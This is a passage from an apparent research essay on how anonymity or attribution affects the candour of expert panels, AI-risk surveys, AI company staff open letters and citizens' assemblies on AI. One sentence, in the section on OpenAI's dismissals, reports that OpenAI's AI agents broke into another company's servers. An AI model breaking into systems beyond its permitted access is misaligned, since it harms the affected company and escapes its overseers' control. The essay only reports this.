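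The FDA was worried that early votes would influence later ones. Suppose 11 experts vote in turn, and each privately reaches the right answer 70 per cent of the time. Their mistakes are independent, yes and no are equally likely to be right, and experts trust their own judgement when the evidence is evenly balanced. The first two vote yes. The third leans towards no, but one of the earlier votes cancels out that opinion and the other still makes yes 70 per cent likely, so the third votes yes too. The fourth learns nothing from that vote and is in the same position. Once either side leads by two, everyone follows it. The majority on this panel will be wrong 16 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent if all 11 vote at once.

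Real panellists discuss the question before they vote, so they know more about each other's views than these imaginary experts do, but some still follow the others. In 2003 a member of a panel on lung medicines said that everyone's answer should probably be no, then voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far". Few people admit this, and a transcript doesn't show who followed the others without saying so.

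In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2019) compared votes from before and after the reform to estimate how often panellists followed earlier votes against their own judgement. Their model assumes that each expert has a private opinion of limited reliability and, under the old rule, also sees the earlier votes. They estimate that around half of panellists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that 9 per cent of the votes cast in turn actually went against the voter's own assessment. The second figure is much lower because willing panellists had no reason to switch when the earlier votes agreed with them. On a panel of 11, 9 per cent is about one vote per question, which could reverse a close result but would seldom matter when most experts agree.

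### A change in the discussion

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* examined 563 panel meetings from 1999 to 2016, covering 1,091 questions. About 45 per cent of votes were unanimous before the new rule and about 26 per cent after it. The usual explanation was that members had stopped copying each other, but the study found that the discussions before the vote had also changed, so the rule may have had more than one effect.

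To measure the breadth of each meeting's discussion, the researchers used a program that maps words so that those with similar meanings sit close together, then calculated how much of the map the meeting's words covered. After 2007, meetings covered more subjects, and members asked each other more questions and shared the speaking time more equally. When the researchers accounted for the breadth of discussion, the voting rule's effect on unanimity fell by more than half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

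Their explanation is that voting in turn let members be lazy. A member who expected to hear several colleagues vote and give their reasons could wait for that information. When everyone votes at once, a member who doesn't understand a safety problem has to ask about it beforehand. This is a kind of discipline effect, but it comes from members no longer seeing colleagues' votes before casting their own, not from a larger audience.

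The decisions may have improved as well. The study counted a recommendation as a mistake if the FDA approved the medicine and it later left the market because it was unsafe or ineffective, or had to carry the agency's most serious warning. Such mistakes became less common after the reform, even though panels recommended slightly more medicines, so the panels had not simply become stricter. This measure misses good medicines that a panel wrongly rejected. Newer medicines have also had less time for problems to appear, which makes recent panels look better unless the comparison allows for it.

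All the panels switched together, which also makes it harder to isolate the effect of the new voting rule. The reform followed the uproar over Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker had withdrawn in 2004, and the FDA was also making it harder for experts with financial conflicts to take part. Panels might have become more careful even under the old voting rule. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (2024), another analysis of FDA panels, found that deliberation makes their advice considerably more accurate, but that changing the rules of deliberation or the membership doesn't improve results in every case.

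The reform also stopped members from attaching conditions to their votes, as they could when voting aloud. When a panel voted 17 to 15 in February 2005 to let Vioxx return to the market, four of the 17 supporters had added restrictions, for example that only children should take it. Urfalino and Costa argue that these four were answering a different question, and that without them the vote would have been 13 to 15 against. In the 38 votes they studied from before the reform, members abstained 0.5 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent afterwards. Some of the lost unanimity may therefore have come from reluctant supporters who could no longer attach conditions, rather than from a change in members' influence on each other.

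Simultaneous voting doesn't remove the influence of whoever speaks first. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* looked at meetings of a panel on heart and circulation devices between 1997 and 2005, some of which used simultaneous votes. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority under either voting method. If people mainly copied the votes before theirs, late voters should have been in the minority less often. But the study left out unanimous votes, where any copying would have been complete. Early speakers may set the direction for most of the panel, leaving late speakers to object. Organisers of an AI panel could draw lots for the speaking order as well as collecting votes simultaneously.

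Experience seems to matter on these panels, as it did at the Federal Reserve. *Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* (Maisel-Campbell, Schlessinger and colleagues, 2022) found that experienced and talkative panellists were more likely to vote against the majority. Confidence could explain both the talking and the dissent, so giving quiet newcomers more time to speak might not make them more likely to dissent.

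### Why the FDA kept the names

A secret ballot would also have stopped members from copying each other. The FDA dismissed the idea in one sentence, saying the public should be able to tell which expert holds each opinion. Urfalino and Costa looked for better reasons to reject it and found one in Bentham's distinction between two kinds of interest. A doctor who runs trials for a company may fear losing the work after voting against its medicine, and a secret ballot protects him or her from that. But a doctor who owns shares in the company gains from its success whether or not anyone knows how he or she voted, so secrecy leaves that interest in place and hides it from everyone else.

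The FDA and its critics worried mostly about financial interests. After the February 2005 meeting, the *New York Times* commissioned an investigation of the panel's financial ties, which found that ten of the 32 members had links to drug companies. Because the votes were public, readers could see how those ten had voted. A secret ballot often would not have hidden members' votes, since 17 of the 38 votes that Urfalino and Costa studied were unanimous, and a unanimous result reveals how everyone voted. They concede that panels might be unanimous less often if they voted in secret.

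An AI panel would face the same choice if some members held shares in AI companies and others depended on grants from those companies. Organisers could partly address this by excluding people with large shareholdings and then deciding how much protection the remaining members need.

Drug panels are an imperfect comparison for AI panels because they receive trial results in a fairly standard form, and the medicine stays the same after approval. Methods for testing AI models are less settled, and a company may replace a model within months. Panellists have more reason to rely on each other's opinions when the evidence is weaker, so simultaneous voting is more attractive for AI than for medicines.

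### Lobbyists' letters

Elster claims that an audience pushes selfish speakers towards public-spirited arguments. Votes can't test this claim because it is about what people say. Naurin tested it by comparing letters that industry lobbyists in the European Union wrote for the public with letters they sent privately to officials. If Elster were right, the private letters would have been more openly selfish than the public ones, but Naurin found the opposite.

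The two kinds of letter probably differed because they had different readers. An official who wants to help an industry needs reasons that will satisfy colleagues and critics, so a sensible lobbyist provides them. The companies that pay the lobbyist also read the public letters, and they want to see someone fighting for them.

Naurin's comparison didn't involve a change of rules. Lobbyists chose what to say in public and in private, and they may have raised different subjects in each. A researcher was able to read the private letters, and a careful lobbyist may have written with that possibility in mind. Officials knew the sender's name in every case.

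Naurin's letters have little in common with the work of a panel of independent experts, but they closely resemble the written submissions AI companies send to governments drafting new rules. Publishing those submissions would let rivals and researchers check the claims in them. Judging by the letters, publication probably wouldn't make the companies argue more for the public's interests and less for their own.

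## Expert advice on AI: unattributed surveys and named panels

Governments also want advice on AI from people who, unlike company lobbyists, aren't paid to take a side. Some of it comes from surveys that hide who gave which answer, and some from panels whose members are publicly named. Comparing these surveys and panels can show what readers are able to check under each identity rule, but not how naming experts affects the quality of their advice, because none of them changed its rule partway through, as the Federal Reserve and the FDA did.

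### 272 experts in three rounds

The most detailed survey is the Delphi study in which Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland led the study. They ran one round a month from September to November 2025, and 214 experts finished all three rounds.

The team found its experts by emailing people in its own database, asking participants to nominate colleagues, approaching others through professional networks, and posting a public form on which people could nominate themselves. It could count invitations only for people in the database and nominated colleagues. It invited 826 of them, and 163 took part. If the team counted those 163 in the same way as the 272 panellists, the other 109 came through the networks or the form. The number of people who saw the form but did not respond is unknown.

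To qualify, people needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research. The team checked this with screening questions at the start of the survey. Panellists then chose the risks they knew enough about to rate. The number claiming expertise in a risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach their decisions.

In later rounds, panellists saw histograms of everyone's ratings and a summary of the other panellists' written comments, with the comments themselves below it, without names. The team used language models to help with the summaries, but panellists could check the summaries against the original comments.

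The experts argued with each other. One objected that users who get toxic content out of a chatbot "aren't clueless victims". Another dismissed some colleagues' reasoning about biased training data as "hand-waving". Anonymity may have made people blunter, but nobody can tell without a named group answering the same questions.

The supplement has no table of changes between rounds, so readers can't tell how many panellists changed their minds. It does quote some who revised a rating. One raised their rating of regulators and governments to "highly responsible" after further reflection, and another raised their rating of AI users to "extremely vulnerable". But the team picked three to five comments per risk, partly for clarity and variety, so the quotations can't show how common such changes were or whether panellists usually moved towards the majority.

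The survey also pre-filled each panellist's earlier answers. This saved time, but an unchanged answer could mean that the panellist had read the objections and rejected them, or had clicked past them. The supplement's examples of feedback on vulnerability come from rounds two and three, while its only example for severity comes from round three. Panellists may therefore have had just one chance to revise the severity probabilities behind the study's best-known result. The team has put its data online, and if the files keep the rounds separate, another researcher could work out which panellists changed their answers and in which direction.

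### How much agreement there was

In the best-known result, experts put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks if governments and companies carry on as they are. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent even if governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

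These figures are averages, which can hide disagreement. Suppose 80 of 100 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 2 per cent and the other 20 put it at 50 per cent. The average is 11.6 per cent, far higher than most of the experts think. Saeri and colleagues report that panellists disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were. Even when names are hidden so that a famous expert carries no extra weight, the experts who give the most extreme numbers have the most influence on the average.

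The team applied a consensus rule to the questions about who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it, which panellists answered on a five-point scale, but not to these probabilities. The rule required at least 90 per cent of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent to be on the median itself. In the supplement, however, the second threshold is 50 per cent. If 55 per cent of panellists chose the median and the rest chose a neighbouring point, the panel would have reached a consensus only under the supplement's version.

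Agreement was strongest at the ends of the scale. The panel reached consensus on 81 per cent of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The scale may explain some of this, because anyone who would have given a higher rating had to choose the top answer.

### Do hidden names keep private interests out?

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in their statement of interests that some panellists may work for organisations with a commercial or political stake in AI. They argue that collecting answers anonymously and reporting them only in aggregate limits how much individual interests can influence the results.

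This is right about a single person acting alone. A panellist who answers 100 per cent instead of 0 moves the average by about 0.6 points if 163 people rate the risk, and by about 3 points if 34 do. But the protection comes from averaging, so it would be just as strong if the team had printed a name beside every answer.

Anonymity lets an employee say that the company's product is dangerous without the company finding out. But like a secret ballot at the FDA, it doesn't remove a shareholder's reasons for playing down the danger.

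Averaging also doesn't correct for an interest that most of the panel shares. If everyone leans the same way, a bigger panel makes the average more precise but no less biased. Only 9 of the 227 panellists who described their employer worked for a frontier AI company (one that builds the most advanced models). Far more worked at universities and research organisations, and many people who study AI risk for a living have a professional interest in other people taking it seriously. That doesn't make them wrong, and most presumably chose the work because they were already worried. The team warns that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than other experts, and that people may be especially concerned about the risks they specialise in.

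Readers can't check how much any of this mattered, because the paper lists panellists' employers by type but doesn't compare the ratings of company staff with those of academics. That comparison would be a good test of the team's claim, but it could weaken the anonymity panellists were promised. The average panellist claimed expertise in about eight of the 24 risks, so the nine frontier staff would supply only about three ratings for each risk. Publishing averages for so few people could come close to publishing their answers. Combining the frontier staff with the 30 panellists from other companies would give about 14 ratings per risk, which is safer but mixes people with different interests.

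The nine frontier employees, who have the most obvious commercial interest, seem to be the hardest panellists to identify from the published names. Apart from the five core researchers, the paper has 183 authors, and it thanks another 54 people by name, so it identifies at most 237 of the 272 panellists. None of the authors lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta as an affiliation. The nine may be among the dozens of authors who call themselves independent, the panellists who chose to stay anonymous, or the people thanked, whose employers the paper doesn't list.

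The same difficulty affects the comments. One panellist argued that the organisation deploying an AI system is mainly responsible for protecting its users' privacy, and cited "my deployer-side experience". If this is true, the argument would be more persuasive because the panellist is accepting blame on behalf of their own industry, but readers have to take the experience on trust.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, and two of the authors work there. According to the team, the bank had no influence over the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. The panel rated finance as one of the sectors most vulnerable to AI risks, which a bank might well care about, but nothing in the paper suggests that the bank steered the result. Because the team disclosed the funding, readers can consider whether it affected the findings.

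### A Delphi study that looked for disagreement

In a Policy Delphi, organisers try to bring out the full range of opinions on a question that has no single correct answer. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, used one to study the future of AI regulation in Europe. They invited 203 experts in April 2024 and received 22 responses in the first round and 19 in the second. Only 12 people answered both rounds, so 29 experts took part in total.

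Respondents didn't know who else was taking part, but the researchers did because they needed to see who had answered twice. Unusually, the researchers let new people join in the second round, and they gave the panel only general findings from the first. They did this because they had collected too much text to pass on and wanted variety rather than convergence.

People who never see the group's typical answer can't drift towards it. But they also can't respond to each other's arguments in any detail, so the study is closer to two linked surveys than to a discussion. It can show that experts disagree, but not whether they would still disagree after hearing a good reply.

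The most useful feature of the design was that respondents rated many proposals for both desirability and likelihood. The policies the experts wanted, such as giving citizens more say over AI, were often ones they didn't expect to happen. The panel included European Commission officials and European Parliament staff, and an official might find it awkward to tell a public hearing that a popular idea is unlikely to be adopted. Anonymity plausibly made this easier to admit, though the researchers didn't test that.

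The panel did agree that whether European AI rules stay useful will depend more on their implementation and enforcement than on their technical details or scope. Only two company respondents took part in the first round and one in the second. With so few, removing names does little to hide industry's views from the researchers, and the result can't represent industry.

Ojanen and colleagues also defined consensus differently. They called it high when more than 80 per cent of respondents chose either of the two answers at the same end of the scale. If 45 per cent of a panel answer 5, 40 per cent answer 4, 10 per cent answer 3 and 5 per cent answer 2, consensus is high by this rule, because 85 per cent chose 4 or 5. By the rule of Saeri and colleagues there is no consensus, because only 40 per cent chose the median answer, 4. Two Delphi reports that both say experts agree could therefore describe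 quite different amounts of agreement.

### One round, 350 answers

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, asked 350 foreign-policy experts what they expect of AI and its governance in 2035. Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 80 per cent expect fragmented governance, and only 5 per cent think domestic regulators and courts will keep up with the technology. More than 70 per cent think a serious accident is the most likely trigger for change.

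The surveyed experts split almost evenly on who will be able to build the most advanced AI. Forty-six per cent expect only a few actors to have that ability, while 54 per cent expect it to spread to dozens of states and other groups. Brandt and Segal think the two camps hold incompatible views about the technology. One expects progress to keep depending on enormous computing power, while the other expects breakthroughs that make advanced models small and cheap.

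This split was recorded before either camp had read the other's reasons, unlike the final figures in a Delphi study. It also depends on a forecast of how the cost of training a model will change, which foreign-policy experts may not know much about. It would help to know who answered, or at least how many had worked with the technology, but the published summary doesn't include the experts' backgrounds or how CFR chose them.

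### Bodies with names on the cover

The best-known named body produces the International AI Safety Report, a review of the research on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. Governments commissioned the report after the AI summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023, and its second edition came out in February 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the body. A group of researchers writes the text and has the final say over its content. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and by international organisations comments on the text, and the outside reviewers include company staff.

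Readers can see who contributed and look up where they work and what they have said before. Bengio has often warned publicly about the dangers of AI, for example, so a sceptic can read the chapters on those dangers with that in mind. Readers can't do the same with an unattributed figure of 50 per cent in a Delphi study. But the writers attribute disagreements to researchers in general, and don't record which contributor took which side or which adviser objected to a paragraph. The names therefore help readers judge the contributors' interests, but not how candid they were with each other.

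The United Nations has gone further in setting formal rules. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes the members after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026, with the United States voting against.

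Those rules address experts' interests, which the Delphi team relied on averaging to offset. A disclosure is most useful when it is public, since the UN may miss a conflict that a rival researcher would spot at once. The rules are less help to a member whose government punishes criticism, because that government can still read the panel's reports and see who signed them, even if the member serves in a personal capacity. A joint report that doesn't attribute individual passages gives such a member some protection, but it also hides any disagreement.

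A third arrangement produced the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how model developers can meet their legal duties. The EU's AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups commented on successive drafts. Model developers also met the chairs in separate workshops, and some campaign groups complained that this gave the developers too much influence. The final text, published in July 2025, doesn't show who asked for which clause.

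Companies then had to decide in public whether to sign. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. This combination is useful because companies could raise awkward problems during the drafting without the press reporting them, and everyone could see at the end which companies accepted the result. However, the public signatures did not show how a clause had become weaker during the drafting.

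| Process | Who chooses the people | Who controls the text | What outsiders can attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues | The research team, partly from volunteers | The research team | Many panellists' names, but no answers |
| Policy Delphi by Ojanen and colleagues | The research team | The research team | Number of respondents by type of employer |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments and international organisations nominate the advisers | The writers | Contributors' names, but no passages |
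| UN scientific panel | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | The members | Members' names and a joint report |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office appoints the chairs | The chairs | The chairs' names and which companies signed |

In each case, someone other than the experts chooses who takes part. A government that wants a reassuring answer can nominate experts likely to give one, and a research team that advertises among people worried about AI will recruit worried people. Published names make the government's selection easier to notice, but readers depend on the research team to describe its recruitment honestly, as Saeri and colleagues did.

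### What AI company staff will sign

People who work at AI companies often know things about the technology that outsiders don't, and they have the most to lose by saying them. There is little direct evidence that they say less under their own names, and most of it comes from open letters that staff can sign anonymously if they choose.

In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a letter about the risks of AI, six of them anonymously, The Hill reported. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies they were worried about. One of their four demands, according to Engadget, was an anonymous system for alerting the public and regulators to risks.

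A much larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), followed two years later. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the signature list on 28 July 2026, the day the letter appeared. That copy has 867 names and 267 entries marked "Anonymous", each with an employer beside it. More people signed later, and the programmer Simon Willison gives a count of 1,324.

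| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share who were anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | about 24% |
| OpenAI | 330 | about 18% |
| Google | 191 | about 35% |
| Meta | 62 | about 18% |

If none of the 267 anonymous signatories would have signed by name, allowing anonymity increased the letter's signatures by 31 per cent. The true effect is probably smaller, because some people will choose anonymity when it is available even if they don't need it.

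Fear of the employer doesn't explain the pattern very well. Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter and the company endorsed it, yet its staff withheld their names more often than Meta's. Many of them may have signed before they knew what the company would say. They may also have worried about how others would react, such as a future employer, hostile strangers online, or relatives who don't share their politics. Six of the 13 signatories in 2024 were anonymous, a larger share, as one would expect of a letter that criticised employers directly, but 13 people are too few to prove much.

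The letter's wording is better evidence of the drawbacks of using names. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a blog post supporting the letter, thezvi argues that its organisers deliberately kept it mild, which allowed people who disagree about the danger to sign. The letter calls for preparing to slow down, not for slowing down now, and it avoids spelling out how bad things could get. The post also quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, who called the letter "softpedaling". Letting people sign anonymously didn't remove the need for mild wording, because the anonymous signatories had to accept the same text as the chief scientists.

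Some employees went well beyond that text under their own names. In the personal comments published with *Pacing the Frontier*, Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", and Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want an indefinite ban on AI development. Some staff at these companies can therefore be blunt in public. But these employees chose to comment, on a day when their employer was supporting the letter, so their comments aren't evidence about colleagues who kept quiet.

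Most employees did not sign the open letter. thezvi quotes an estimate, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of those at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The rest may have disagreed with the letter, been afraid to sign it, or never opened the email. Unlike an open letter, a survey of all staff with unattributed answers could distinguish those who disagreed from those who were afraid.

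### Who checks an anonymous signature

An entry reading "Anonymous, Google" is credible only if someone checked that the signatory worked at Google. In a message that thezvi reproduces, an OpenAI employee known online as Roon said they had signed with their real name and the organisers had replaced it with the better-known pseudonym. At least in that case, the organisers knew who the signatory was and the public didn't, which is close to verified anonymity.

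Other letters have used different checks. The Center for AI Safety, which organised a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023, built a system to verify signatories by email and then decided which of them were prominent enough to list. A later statement on superintelligence relied partly on its signatories to identify fake signatures. Either method could expose an employee who wants to stay anonymous. Confirming a work email address is good proof of employment, but the employer may be able to read the message. Asking other signatories to vouch for someone means telling them who that person is.

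Publishing only prominent names also brings back the status effect. The *Pacing the Frontier* website lists chief scientists and company founders at the top and nearly all the anonymous entries at the very end. This order makes sense for organisers who want attention from politicians, but a reader who looks at the first 20 signatures sees people with far more power, and far less to fear, than those listed further down.

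### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all signed the July letter by name. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety committees, the three wrote that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the three had broken rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

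The researchers don't claim that they were fired for signing the letter. By their count, 394 OpenAI employees signed it, and the company had endorsed it. The dispute is about how they dealt with outsiders and with confidential material. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate how its AI agents had broken into another company's servers. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. Wang described opening an executive's email by accident and reporting it within minutes. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI has repeatedly denied punishing them for being outspoken.

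The claim that colleagues are now afraid comes from people with a grievance, and nobody has surveyed those colleagues. Still, staff can become more careful without knowing who is right, because if they can't tell which conversations might get them fired, the safest course is to have fewer of them. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such guidance might do more for candour than any change to the identity rule.

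An unattributed survey wouldn't have helped these three. An incident investigator has to ask follow-up questions, see documents and know whom to call back. A Delphi study suits an employee who wants to say that a type of risk is more serious than the company admits, but it is nearly useless for explaining what went wrong on a particular day, because the explanation itself would identify the employee.

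### The missing comparison

None of these surveys, panels and letters compared the same AI experts under both identity rules, or randomly split one group between the two. Saeri and colleagues' 272 panellists and the contributors to the International AI Safety Report were selected by different people and answered different questions, so if one group sounds more alarmed, anonymity is only one of many possible reasons. The closest to a proper test is the peer-review trial by Rastogi and colleagues, which assigned AI researchers at random, but they were judging conference papers, and few people risk their careers over the score they give.

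Such a trial would need a lot of experts. On the risk from dangerous AI capabilities, the Delphi panel's average probability of catastrophe was 21.5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16.9 to 26.4. If all 120 panellists who claimed expertise in that risk answered, the interval implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 27 points. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of d points between a signed and an unsigned group, at the usual 5 per cent threshold, each group needs about

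n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 27² / d²

people. For a difference of 10 points that is 114 in each group, and for 5 points it is 457. Splitting those 120 specialists in half would reliably reveal only a gap of about 14 points, which is large enough to change most readings of the study.

A cheaper design would have each expert answer some questions by name and others anonymously, chosen at random. Researchers could then compare each expert's named and anonymous answers, so it would matter less that some experts are generally more pessimistic. A third version could show only the expert's field and type of employer, to test how much of the effect comes from the name itself.

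Recruitment would be the hardest part. Organisers can't publish people's names without their consent, so they would have to ask for it before assigning anyone to a group. Experts who fear being named would refuse, and the trial would measure the effect of being named only on the people who mind it least. The organisers could at least count the refusals by employer and offer everyone who refused an unsigned version of the same questionnaire.

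## Public deliberation on AI: assemblies and online platforms

An employee of an AI company can lose their job for speaking openly about its products. Residents chosen by lottery to discuss AI rarely run that risk, but they may still hesitate to contradict a software engineer at their table or a neighbour they will meet again. In three recent assemblies, in Taiwan, Switzerland and the United States, members could see each other while they talked, but those in Taiwan and the United States gave their final answers without their names attached. Other organisers have held no meeting and worked only from written opinions.

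### An afternoon of video calls in Taiwan

On 23 March 2024, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held an online assembly on how large platforms should use AI to protect "information integrity", meaning roughly that people can trust what they read and see. The assembly used deliberative polling, in which a random sample of people fill in a questionnaire, discuss the subject in small groups, put questions to experts, and fill in the questionnaire again. The result is the share of people who support each proposal after the discussion, and how much that share has changed. Participants don't have to agree on a recommendation.

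The Ministry of Digital Affairs' official record, *"Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity" Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, reports that the organisers sent 200,000 text messages from the government's official number. They received 1,760 valid replies, less than 1 per cent, and chose participants from among them to match the population by sex, age and region. On the day, 447 people attended both sessions, in 44 groups of about ten. They were far from typical in other respects. About 88 per cent had a college degree, and 93 per cent used a computer or the internet at work, although the organisers had aimed for 54 per cent.

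The groups met on a Stanford University platform that runs without a human moderator, described in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026). Participants appear on video under a screen name, so the other members of a group saw a face but not necessarily a full name. Anyone who wants to speak joins a queue that the whole room can see and gets 45 seconds by default. The software privately prompts anyone who has been silent for about three minutes. Guests do give a real name when they log in, and organisers can watch a room without appearing in it and read a transcript showing who made each remark.

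Twelve of the 44 groups consisted of people with digital jobs and the other 32 of ordinary citizens. This kept lay members from deferring to professionals, but it also meant that lay members had no professionals in their group to question. Members rated the equality of participation at 8.12 out of 10. However, people may not notice who kept quiet, and the platform's logs of each person's speaking time could provide a better measure. Gelauff and colleagues counted 468 people who entered at least one room and spent a total of 582 hours there, or about 75 minutes each.

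Support for most proposals was very high before the discussion and slightly lower after it. Afterwards, 85 per cent agreed that platforms should bear the primary responsibility for information integrity, and 86 per cent that the government should. At least 71 per cent must have agreed with both, so these results are of little help to a ministry choosing between them. Support changed most for making platforms disclose their algorithms, falling from 83 to 56 per cent. The groups also leaned towards giving every platform user a unique anonymous digital ID, a form of verified anonymity.

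Some of these changes may not be due to the discussion, because people often answer differently the second time. The ministry's record describes no comparison group. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, a Stanford research centre, describes a forum with a comparison group, which Meta held on the same platform in October 2024. About 900 people in five countries deliberated on AI agents, while about 1,000 others answered both questionnaires without deliberating.

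Nobody measured candour in Taiwan. Gelauff and colleagues describe two experiments that suggest the setting, at least, may matter less than expected. In Finland, researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person, on ordinary video calls with a moderator, or on the Stanford platform, and opinions shifted similarly in all three. Results were much the same in an audio-only trial in Nepal. But the results would also look like this if people held back equally in every setting.

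### What the assembly can take credit for

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister at the time, has since described much more dramatic results. In Tang's account, three ideas passed a final vote. More than 85 per cent of the members were happy with the package, and the rest could accept it. Two months later, a law regulated the advertisements, and in 2025 deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 per cent. Tang attributes that figure to official sources.

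The ministry's record supports only part of this. It reports answers to a questionnaire, and no vote on a package. Several proposals did get about 85 per cent support, but the remaining 15 per cent gave scores of 5 or less on a scale from 0 to 10, a range that includes outright opposition. None of the proposals with published figures is about advertising. The record does mention a draft anti-fraud law requiring online advertisements to disclose deepfakes of people, but the cabinet had already proposed it, and the ministry presents it as matching what the public expected. Taiwan's legislature passed the law in July 2024, nearly four months after the assembly.

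The assembly deserves credit for the fall in scams only if it changed the law and the law reduced the scams. The law plausibly reduced them, since platforms that risk a penalty have a reason to check who is advertising. But the platforms' own measures and police work may also have helped, and some scammers may have moved from advertisements to private messages, where officials are less likely to count them.

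It is harder to show that the assembly changed the law. Before the discussion began, about 90 per cent of participants already wanted heavy fines for platforms that misuse AI, and a similar share wanted the government to suspend offending systems, so an ordinary survey would have found the same majorities. The assembly did show that most of this support remained after participants heard the opposing arguments, and a minister can cite that when companies object. The Ministry of Digital Affairs planned to meet stakeholders in April, according to its announcement, *The moda hosts online citizens' deliberative assembly for utilizing AI*. At a meeting on 17 April, international technology companies responded positively to the idea of submitting their language models for official evaluation.

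Another Taiwanese law shows how much a law's success depends on its details. Since 2023, election candidates have been able to ask the police to examine a suspected deepfake and, if the police confirm it, to demand that platforms remove it. Lin (2026) writes in *Taiwan's Election Needs a Deepfake Law That Works* that nobody has reported an election deepfake this way in three years, and contrasts this with Taiwan's separate laws on scam and sexual deepfakes. If the scam law did work, its drafters and enforcers probably deserve much of the credit.

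### A survey and an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland

In November 2025, researchers in Lausanne and Geneva combined a survey on AI with a citizens' assembly. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the AI Center at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, reports both. The federal statistics office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and 734 people answered an online questionnaire. Of these, 177 were willing and able to spend four days at an assembly, and the organisers chose 40 of them by weighted lottery.

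The members met in person over two weekends and agreed to keep their group discussions confidential. On the second day, an exercise showed them how unequally people may share speaking time. They heard experts and two members of the national parliament, picked five main issues, and split into five groups to draft proposals. The full assembly then voted on which proposals to keep and edited the text on a large screen while everyone watched. The published report attributes nothing to individual members.

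The survey and the assembly gave noticeably different weight to the same subjects.

| Subject | Survey of 734 | Assembly of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | Top policy priority, chosen by 68% | Part of a wider issue on responsible practices |
| Unemployment | A policy priority for about 17% | One of the five issues, with a levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses |
| AI that people can't control | 63% very or extremely concerned | A general call to limit AI's autonomous decisions, but no proposal devoted to it |
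| Telling people from machines | 90% want AI systems to identify themselves | A label certifying human work |
| Who should govern AI | 31% chose the Swiss government, 27% didn't know | A new federal office for AI |

Identity was only one of many differences between the survey and the assembly, so the results don't show that people worry about themselves when they answer alone and about their neighbours' jobs when they sit with them. The assembly's members had spent four days learning, while most survey respondents had probably spent a few minutes. The survey asked people to choose up to two priorities from a fixed list, so choosing privacy often meant leaving out employment. The assembly chose five issues and could include both.

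The members also differed from the other respondents. People who placed themselves on the right (8 to 10 on a scale of 10) made up 11.2 per cent of the survey and 6.8 per cent of the volunteers, though the lottery raised their share to 8.1 per cent. With only 40 members, chance can shift the group's opinions a good deal. If half the population held a view, the share in a random group of 40 could easily be as low as 35 per cent or as high as 65 per cent.

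A better comparison was possible because all 40 members had filled in the survey before they met. Organisers could ask them to rank the same priorities again at the end to see how far their opinions had moved. They could also have a random half sign their forms, but with only 20 people in each half, the effect of signing would have to be very large to be detected.

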